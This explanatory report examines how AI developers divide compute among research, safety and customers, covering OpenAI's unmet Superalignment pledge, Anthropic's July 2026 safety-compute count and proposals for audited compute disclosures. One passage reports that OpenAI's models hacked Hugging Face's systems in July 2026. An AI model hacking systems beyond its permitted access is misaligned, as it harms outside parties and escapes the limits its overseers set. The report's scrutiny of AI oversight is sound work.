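# How employees and outsiders can influence or check the way AI developers divide compute, budgets and research effort

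## How an AI company divides its compute, and who has no vote

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on very large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers call the chips' processing capacity compute and usually measure it in hours of chip use. A developer uses its compute to build new models, test ideas for later ones, study how to keep models under control and answer customers' requests. Each of these uses could absorb more compute than it gets, so the company has to divide the supply among uses and teams, which is called compute allocation. A few executives decide the allocation in private. Most employees have no formal part in the decision, and neither do outsiders who use the models or are affected by them.

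Executives also divide money and staff in private, but compute is often scarcer at these companies. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, who co-founded the company, told the journalist Kim that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have. He said the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate it.

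### What the chips are for

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, a program adjusts them little by little, over an enormous body of text, images or practice problems, until the model's output is good. The last and usually best-known step is the final training run, which produces the version the company releases. Much other work comes first, including running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing which ideas work, and training whole models that the company never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

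Most of this is capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Safety research aims to make them controllable, understandable or less harmful. It also needs chips, because its experiments also consist of training and running models. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

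Inference means running a finished model. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the company's own staff and, increasingly, the AI agents that work for them. Internal use is growing fast. *Leading AI companies*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its October 2026 entry that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was roughly doubling every month. Internal use also makes it harder to separate inference from research in a company's compute accounts, because an agent that writes code for an experiment is using inference to do research.

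### How large the shares are

No leading developer publishes a full breakdown by use, so the best general picture comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts each company's capacity into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.74 million for OpenAI (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used some 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that date.

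The split between research and development (R&D) and inference is harder to see. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spreads over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled it, which brought R&D to about $5 billion, nearly three quarters of the total. The numbers are approximate because the documents dated from September 2024 and contained projections for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

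| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final training runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | no estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | no estimate | 12.3% |

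Epoch AI based the Anthropic row on press reports, treating the reported training bill as R&D compute and deriving the inference bill from the company's profit margin. The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu estimated what their released models had cost to train. In all three companies for which an estimate exists, most of the research money went to exploration rather than to the runs that produced a named model. These are shares of spending, and exploration's share of the calculations performed would be smaller because exploratory work uses chips less efficiently than a final run does.

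The split between research and serving customers changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after heavily favoring research in 2024. Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction, since serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. Total spending has also grown beyond the figures in the table. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

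None of these estimates separates safety research from capabilities research. Whatever safety teams receive lies somewhere inside the R&D column.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In a 2025 podcast interview, Brockman gave the most detailed public account of how a company allocates compute. Top executives first split the company's compute between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research part among teams and projects. A small operations team below them tracks the chips and reassigns them as projects wind down and others start.

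Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's product side when Brockman gave the interview. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business in Simo's place. So the executive who described the split between research and products now runs one of the two sides that compete for compute. Sam Altman remains chief executive. Mark Chen was chief research officer and Jakub Pachocki chief scientist when each spoke to the press in the first half of 2026.

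Employees have described the same procedure. Fortune (2024) learned from people familiar with one safety team that OpenAI reassessed its compute allocation budget every quarter, and that this budget gave the team far less than the 20% of compute the company had publicly pledged to its work. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report that drew on ten current and former employees, reports that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project could start. People close to the company said that in the months before the report, researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test an idea properly.

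Chen rejected that account, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers rather than managers. But if inference took about half of the compute in 2025, as Epoch AI estimated, long-term research could not have had a majority, because the other half also had to cover training the next commercial model. Chen may have been counting differently, or describing a later quarter. Nobody outside the company can tell, and probably few people inside it can.

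In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator so popular that the company could not keep up with requests. Executives moved compute from research to the product. Brockman later called the decisions very painful and, in words Gizmodo quoted, described them as "sacrificing the future for the present".

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed much more about its finances in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a long registration document, the S-1. It disclosed almost nothing about who divides its compute or by what rule. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), found that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it decides the split among training, research and serving.

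The S-1 is clearer on who holds power in general. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a structure in which chief executive Dario Amodei and six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect a majority of the board, and management would run the company from day to day. Because compute allocation is day-to-day business, a buyer of Anthropic's shares would have hardly more influence over it than an outsider who owns none.

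Even less is public about how Google divides its compute than about OpenAI, where outsiders at least know which executives to ask. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, shares a vast stock of chips with Google's other products and with customers who rent computing from Google. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using between about 1 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how Google allocates chips among those uses. Its estimate for Meta's laboratory is nearly as wide, for the same reason.

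### What the contracts settle in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly under contracts that run for years and limit what anyone can later change.

Reuters published the first figures for Anthropic on 29 September 2026, after seeing a confidential draft of its S-1. CNA carried the report as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and told investors that about 80% of the sum was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Under its agreement with Google, for example, Anthropic must pay the difference if it buys less than a promised minimum.

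The total has grown with every version of the document. It was $895.4 billion in the amended filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the next, on 10 November, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports another $150 to $175 billion, not included in the total, that Anthropic expects it might pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

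Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to data centers depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining 76% or so is firm, close to the share in the earlier draft. The largest exit right is in the agreement with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods run out in early 2027. Anthropic can leave its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

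These contracts fix how much Anthropic must pay, to whom and until when, but not how it uses the chips. A company that treats its compute as one shared pool can move capacity from serving to safety research within a quarter, as OpenAI moved it in the opposite direction for the image generator. Employees or outsiders who want a different split can therefore press for it at any time. Those who want a smaller total have to act before Anthropic signs, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of need.

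An opinion article in Common Dreams, written while only the $518 billion figure was public, argues that Anthropic's non-cancelable commitments and quarterly reporting to shareholders together create a strong incentive against any pause in development, even one that its own safety researchers might recommend. The article asks US regulators to delay the share sale until Anthropic discloses whether its contracts would allow a safety pause without penalty. The worry looks overstated for a short pause. Anthropic had more demand from customers than it could serve, and in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of extra short-term compute at higher prices, so it could have used chips freed from training to serve paying customers. The argument is stronger for a pause of several years, because customers may leave a company whose models stop improving, and the company would still owe the minimum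 payments.

### Four degrees of participation

Here, a non-elected stakeholder is a person or group affected by a company's decisions who neither holds public office nor was put in charge by its owners. The term includes employees, members of a staff council (even though their colleagues elected them), outside auditors, advocacy groups, patients in a country where hospitals use the company's model, and the public. It excludes ministers, regulators and directors appointed by shareholders.

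Participation by such people is usually divided into four levels, from least to most influence: information (they are told), consultation (they are heard), joint decision (they have a vote) and veto (they can block). OpenAI's image launch can illustrate all four. Suppose the company's researchers had had a small elected panel in March 2025.

With a right to information, the panel would have learned how many chips were leaving research, for how long, and which projects would stop. It could not have changed the decision, but its members could have replanned their experiments, and they would have had a record to check later statements against about how much compute research receives. The timing would also have mattered. The outside world heard about the transfer from Brockman well after it happened, when it was too late to act on the information.

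With a right to consultation, executives would have had to hear the panel before moving anything. The panel might have proposed a limit on images per user, or asked that only some projects bear the loss. Executives could still have gone ahead as planned. How much consultation is worth depends on whether they must also give reasons for refusing.

Joint decision would have given the panel votes on the transfer itself. Its power would then have depended on its share of the votes. With two votes out of ten, it could have argued its case but still been outvoted. With five out of ten, it could have deadlocked the decision, leaving the outcome to whoever broke the tie.

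A veto would have let the panel stop the transfer. The chips would have stayed with research, and users would have waited for their images. A veto is the top rung of the ladder, but its holder can only keep chips where they are, not send them elsewhere. A veto over cuts would therefore be very valuable to a safety team that already has a good share of the chips, but of little use to one that has almost none.

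### The case for a wider say, and the case against

The moral argument starts from who bears the risk. Anthropic has told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the Common Dreams article objects that warning investors does nothing for the public, who bear that risk without having been asked. Investors can refuse to buy, but most of the people exposed have no such choice. But the article also demands licences and a legal power to halt development, which are tasks for Congress. Someone who accepts its premise could therefore conclude that elected governments should decide, and that staff panels and advocacy groups are a poor substitute.

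The other argument, which favours employees in particular, is that researchers who ask for chips and do not get them know which experiments the company is not running. The Fortune and Financial Times reports existed only because such people talked to journalists. But a researcher whose project lost out is not a neutral judge of whether it deserved to. A formal channel would not remove that bias, though it would let managers answer the complaint with figures, which they rarely do in the press.

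Companies have a serious reason to keep their compute allocation secret. If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, then, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A project-by-project breakdown would show competitors the company's best guesses about what works. That is a strong reason not to publish the breakdown, but a much weaker objection to publishing one total for safety research or showing the details to a few people bound by confidentiality.

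Choosing among hundreds of research projects takes technical judgement that a panel of citizens will not have and a staff panel will have only in some areas. Deciding how to divide the total into large shares is less technical. The share that should go to safety work, for example, depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and chip engineers have no special authority on that.

Owners could also object to giving anyone else a binding vote. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion at the start of 2026 because they expected revenue, and managers who let non-owners bind them would have to explain why to those investors. This objection is somewhat weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, companies with a stated public purpose beside profit. Both companies also face competition. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean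 that Anthropic will not slow its development on its own, and that restraint is useful only if it covers the whole industry. If so, a staff vote for restraint inside one company would mostly shift customers to its rivals. This argument applies less to moving a few per cent of compute from one research team to another than to slowing down.

Executives would object first that a panel is too slow. When the image generator overloaded OpenAI's servers, a panel that needed a week to meet would have been useless or harmful. But such emergencies are a small part of compute allocation. OpenAI reviewed its budget every quarter, and Anthropic signs its supply contracts a year or more before the chips arrive, so there is time to ask people what they think.

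## Promised and published shares of compute

The few figures on safety research's share of compute come from the companies and people who have worked there. OpenAI promised a share in July 2023, and the company and former staff disagree about what it promised and whether it delivered. Anthropic made no such promise, but in September 2026 it published how much compute safety research had used in one week.

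### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment on 5 July 2023. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, and OpenAI gave the team four years to achieve it for future systems far more intelligent than any person. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates 20% of the compute it has secured to date "to this effort". Later, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem as a whole. It calls the new team its chief bet but expects many teams to contribute.

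Descriptions of OpenAI's promise soon omitted the words "to date". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute it had secured over the next four years, which changes a share of existing chips into a share of future ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Even Leike omitted the words when he wrote that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", in a post that AIwire quoted in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

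### What the team received

In Kahn's May 2024 Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work all confirmed that the team never got its promised share of compute.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips, which staff called "flex" compute, between the quarterly budget reviews. Executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

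The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's vote and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing among executives to win an argument about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the company's public commitment depended largely on Sutskever's influence inside it.

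The team published research, including a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of compute had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned two days later, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its remaining members, about 25 people, other work. The team had lasted about ten months of a planned four years. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said they would put much more weight on testing the models then in development.

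Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the case in their New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). They drew on more than a hundred interviews, according to *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, a summary of the article. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, reports that the team's actual allocation was between 1% and 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware.

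In the summer of 2024 several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, that it had always meant this for safety efforts across the whole company, not just that team, and that it was upholding the commitment. Altman posted the same on X.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports its 2024 reply, since OpenAI did write that many teams would contribute. But they were to contribute to aligning superintelligent systems, which OpenAI described as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products, such as preventing misuse, bias and disinformation. The 2024 reply is broad enough to include that existing work. A company that already spends compute on filtering harmful requests to its chatbot could meet the commitment as the reply describes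 it without doing any more experiments on superintelligence.

### How much compute 20% was

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose a company has a capacity of 100 units of compute a year in 2023, and that capacity triples every year. The table compares a 20% share of each year's capacity with two readings of a pledge based on 2023 capacity.

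| Year | Capacity | 20% of current capacity | Fixed 20 units a year | Fixed 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Four years | 4,000 | 800 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

The two fixed readings differ in what "compute we've secured" means. If it means a set of chips, a fifth of those chips is reserved for four years, which gives 20 units a year. If it means one year's worth of chip time, a fifth of that is spread over the four years, which gives 5 units a year. The newsletter's reading, a fifth of everything, is forty times as large as the smallest. A company could postpone the whole smallest version to the last year and still deliver it with less than 1% of that year's capacity.

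OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites OpenAI's own figures, measured by the electricity the chips can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of the 2025 capacity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the share of computing power would be smaller still.

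This makes the 1% to 2% figure hard to interpret. If it is a share of OpenAI's whole capacity while the team existed, it is a small fraction of what most people thought OpenAI had promised, and well below the reading of 20 units a year. But it is not far below the reading of 5 units a year once capacity has grown, and it fits a schedule that leaves most of the compute for the end. If the pledge is read literally and safety work by every team counts, OpenAI could still meet it by July 2027, when the four years end, though nobody outside the company has the figures to tell whether it is on course. Even so, it was a poor promise to the 25 people who had joined the team partly because of it.

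### What a checkable pledge has to specify

An outsider can check a developer's pledge of compute only if the pledge states what total the share is measured against, what period it covers, what the compute is for, how the developer will report its use, and what happens if the developer breaks it.

The base of a compute share is the total it is measured against, which could be all compute, only R&D compute, or only the chips the company owned or rented on a certain day. The base also needs a unit that corrects for chip quality. If the Superalignment team did get the oldest hardware, counting chip-hours would have overstated its computing power, while counting H100 equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses, would have adjusted for the chips' age.

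A promise of compute over several years has to include intermediate deadlines. With only a four-year total, executives can put off providing most of the compute until the people who asked for it have left, as happened at OpenAI. Quarterly minimums would have fit OpenAI's existing budget process.

A company that promises compute for a particular purpose has to say which work counts and who decides in doubtful cases. OpenAI's two versions of its pledge and its 2024 reply give three different purposes: one team, one research problem, or safety in general.

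A developer can report compute shares without publishing them. A quarterly statement from OpenAI showing how much compute the team was owed and how much it had used would have ended the confusion in the first quarter, without revealing anything to competitors. Outside auditors could check such a statement and confirm its accuracy to everyone else.

OpenAI named no remedy if the team got less compute than promised. The team's leaders could ask, argue and finally resign. Staff who talked to Kahn did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity.

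A pledge with all five might read as follows. In every quarter of 2027, at least 8% of R&D compute, counted in H100 equivalents, will go to projects on a published list of safety topics. The company will report the figure to its safety staff and an outside auditor within 30 days, and will add any shortfall to the next quarter's minimum. The 8% is an illustration. Few executives would like signing this, because they would lose the freedom to move chips at short notice. But it would probably require less compute than the July 2023 pledge as most readers understood it.

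### Anthropic's count for one week in July 2026

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. It covers how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs, how well Anthropic oversees the AI agents that work on its systems, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

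IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest press account of the compute count. Anthropic counted the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, excluding compute used to answer customers' requests, and separated safety research from the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the contents of the safety category as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation (tests of what a model can and will do).

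Two counting rules kept the safety figure low. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. It also left out the compute that runs safety classifiers, programs that screen requests to a model and its answers for danger.

Anthropic calculated that about 6% of the R&D compute went to safety research. For research carried out by AI agents, the safety share was about 12%.

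Press reports disagreed about that second number. Ghaffary, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the 12% as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven research, rather than by safety work. Soni, IT之家 and Infobae all give the version above, in which both numbers are safety shares of different totals, and they are almost certainly right. Ghaffary seems to mix up the compute count with Anthropic's separate measure of how it monitors agents.

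If 12% of the agents' research compute went to safety but only 6% of all R&D compute did, the agents used at most half of the total, because otherwise their safety work alone would have exceeded 6%. Suppose they used a quarter. Their safety work would then make up 3% of all R&D compute, and only 4% of the remaining compute would have gone to safety. Large training runs probably explain much of the gap, since they use a lot of compute and count as capabilities research.

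The 6% is also a share of only part of Anthropic's compute. Since at most 27% of the compute bill went to serving customers, safety research probably received between 4% and 6% of the total. If July's share held for the third quarter, safety research used very roughly $400 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent. Comparing this share with the 1% to 2% at OpenAI would be unfair to both companies, because the OpenAI figure covers one team two or three years earlier, and nobody has defined the total it is a share of.

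One week is a small sample, and the safety share can rise or fall without any change in safety research. If a large training run doubles the compute in use for research, the share falls from 6% to 3% although the safety teams have lost nothing. Reuters reported that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which would let readers see whether July was typical. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such counts and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

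The last point may well be true, though it is convenient for Anthropic. OpenAI took the opposite view in 2023, when it planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to multiply its work. A 6% share may be ample if most useful safety research needs little compute. But if OpenAI's plan was sound, 6% is small, and the case for a larger share gets stronger as AI agents become able to turn compute directly into research.

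Anthropic's count specifies the total it is measured against, the period it covers and what the compute was used for. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the figures. The count sets no target that anyone could enforce and, like the S-1, does not explain how Anthropic decides to divide its compute. It gives employees and outsiders a number to argue about that they did not have before.

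### Experiments that are both safety and capabilities work

Anthropic's rule for mixed work matters because much research is mixed. For example, the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper studies a problem people may one day face, which is supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers use a weaker model in place of the human supervisor to train a stronger one. The result is bad news for human supervision if the strong model only learns its teacher's mistakes, but offers some hope if it does much better than its teacher.

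Anthropic gave this problem to a group of AI agents in April 2026 and described the result in *When AI builds itself*. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The measure is the part of the gap that a method closes:

share of gap recovered = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

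For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

This is safety research by any ordinary definition, since it concerns the control of systems that people cannot fully check. But a method that gets a strong model to perform well after poor teaching would also make a company's models more capable, by helping to train them on tasks for which it has few correct answers. The experiment also showed that agents can run a research project from start to finish, and Anthropic presents it as evidence that AI is speeding up AI development.

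The experiment's compute cost about $18,000, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every fifteen seconds in the third quarter of 2026. Counting the experiment would barely change a developer's compute shares, whichever category it was put in.

OpenAI's pledge had the same overlap from the start. A "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" is a system that can do AI research, and a company that has one can also use it for research other than alignment. OpenAI could have kept its pledge by spending the whole 20% on training such a system, while moving faster towards the superintelligence that the team was supposed to make safe.

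The rule for classifying work can affect the reported safety share more than the research itself does. In a hypothetical week, 6 units of R&D compute go to purely safety work, 84 to purely capabilities work and 10 to work that serves both equally. The company could honestly report a safety share of 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it split the mixed work evenly, or 16% if it counted all the mixed work as safety.

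Anthropic chose the strictest of the three rules and calls its figure conservative, which is fair for evenly mixed work. The rule does not help with work that is mainly but not wholly about safety, such as evaluation. Anthropic counts evaluation as safety work, and much of it is, but developers also use tests of a model's abilities to decide how to train the next one.

Classifying compute by team is simpler and avoids arguments about single experiments, but managers can raise the safety share by moving a group between departments. Classifying by stated purpose relies on the people who write the project descriptions, and they have a reason to mention safety in every one once the share becomes a target. Classifying by effect would be the most meaningful, but often nobody knows the effect until long after the experiment.

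In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including its type, its user, the model and data involved and the hours used, and then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. This avoids having to define safety research, which suits their aim of slowing capabilities research. It is less useful to a safety team, because it puts safety research in the same category as serving customers. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%.

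Even honest people can therefore draw the boundary differently enough to change the share by several percentage points, which is as much as the whole share Anthropic reported. Tracking one company's figure over time under an unchanged rule is more informative than comparing two companies.

### Counting papers and people

For the other developers, outsiders have to count what they can see.

In January 2026 an outside researcher counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, and the researcher fitted a trend for each company. The safety share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised the researcher, given the company's reputation.

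Much of this may come from how the companies publish. Anthropic puts many safety papers on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its work on language models. More importantly, all three companies publish safety research fairly freely and keep most of what they learn about building better models secret, so publications tend to overstate the safety share. A count also gives the same weight to a paper that cost a few thousand dollars and one that cost millions.

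In March 2026 the columnist Olson roughly estimated, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That may be about right, but a headcount is little guide to how much compute those people get. In early 2024 OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people and had published a paper the previous December, but counting its staff or publications would not have revealed that executives were refusing it chips.

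Job titles are also a poor guide to how a developer divides its research effort, because an engineer who builds the software for training runs may spend a third of the year on safety tests. AI agents now do much of the work, and headcounts don't include them. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

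OpenAI also has a better measure of staff effort, the number of weeks researchers record for each area of work, which is harder to inflate than job titles. From January to September 2026, the weeks recorded for safety and alignment grew by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who changed fields, and growth sped up after OpenAI's models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. The 77% figure doesn't show whether safety's share of research weeks rose, because that also depends on how much the total grew. If safety started at 10% of all research weeks and the total grew by half, its share would have risen to just under 12%. If the total had doubled, its share would have fallen to about 9%.

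## Outside auditors and whistleblowers

Anthropic calculated its own 6% figure from records that only it holds. Most of what AI developers publish has the same weakness. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model makers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. Claims about compute are harder to check than most, because outsiders can run a released model but can't see the company's chips. Checking them requires either an outsider with access to the company's records or an employee who discloses the information.

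### Dean and Larsen's method

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, set out step by step how an outsider could check a company's compute figures. The result would be what the group calls a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular, independently audited statement of how a company used its compute. Its purpose is pacing, which means deliberately delaying more capable models, but a safety researcher could also use the records to check whether the promised chips had arrived.

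The company starts with a log of every job on its chips. The entry for a research job links to its code and datasets, to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it. Without the links to jobs and agents, an auditor could not follow an agent that launches further experiments on its own. The entry for a request to a finished model includes the text, unless the company has agreed in the customer's contract to keep no data.

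Next the company adds up the hours in one unit, such as H100 equivalents. It then labels each job as capabilities work or not, partly with AI and partly by hand. A job counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it is mainly about safety, which is a stricter test than Anthropic's July rule. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were spare, broken or newly installed, since leaving those chips out would make them an obvious place to run unrecorded jobs.

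The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies an outside auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it labelled as non-capabilities work. Finally, the auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, for a company that isn't slowing down and for one that is.

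| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 66% is the sum of the first two rows. Dean and Larsen include customer traffic that the company trains on because a company could otherwise produce training data through its public product and report the compute as customer service. The column adds up to 100% only if that 2% is added to the 19%, and the same is true of the paced column.

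In this example, pacing frees 46 percentage points of compute, of which 32 go to customers and 7 go to non-capabilities research, which includes safety research. Employees who wanted more safety research could therefore win a drastic slowdown and see most of the freed compute go to customers. Even so, non-capabilities research would rise from about 6% of R&D compute, close to the share Anthropic reported for July, to more than a third.

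Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

### Ways to misreport, and the 6% error

An auditor has to verify that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes these as the two halves of the job. A dishonest company can try to deceive the auditor about either.

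The simplest way to distort the visible part is to mislabel a project. A company could list research on how models learn from weak supervision, like the project OpenAI's Superalignment team published, as non-capabilities work, with a truthful description that leaves out its commercial use. It could also change the weights it uses to compare chips. Suppose it uses 100 hours on new chips for research and 100 hours on old chips to serve customers. If a new chip is worth four old ones, research takes 80% of the compute. If the company uses a ratio of three, research's reported share falls to 75% with no change in the jobs it runs. That is a good reason to make companies publish the ratios.

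Compute that the auditor can't see is harder to deal with. A company could rent chips through another firm, or its researchers could use a competitor's public model for part of their work. It could also run research through its own public product, where the work would be logged under an ordinary customer account. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and mislabelled capabilities work, because both can happen without anybody deciding to lie.

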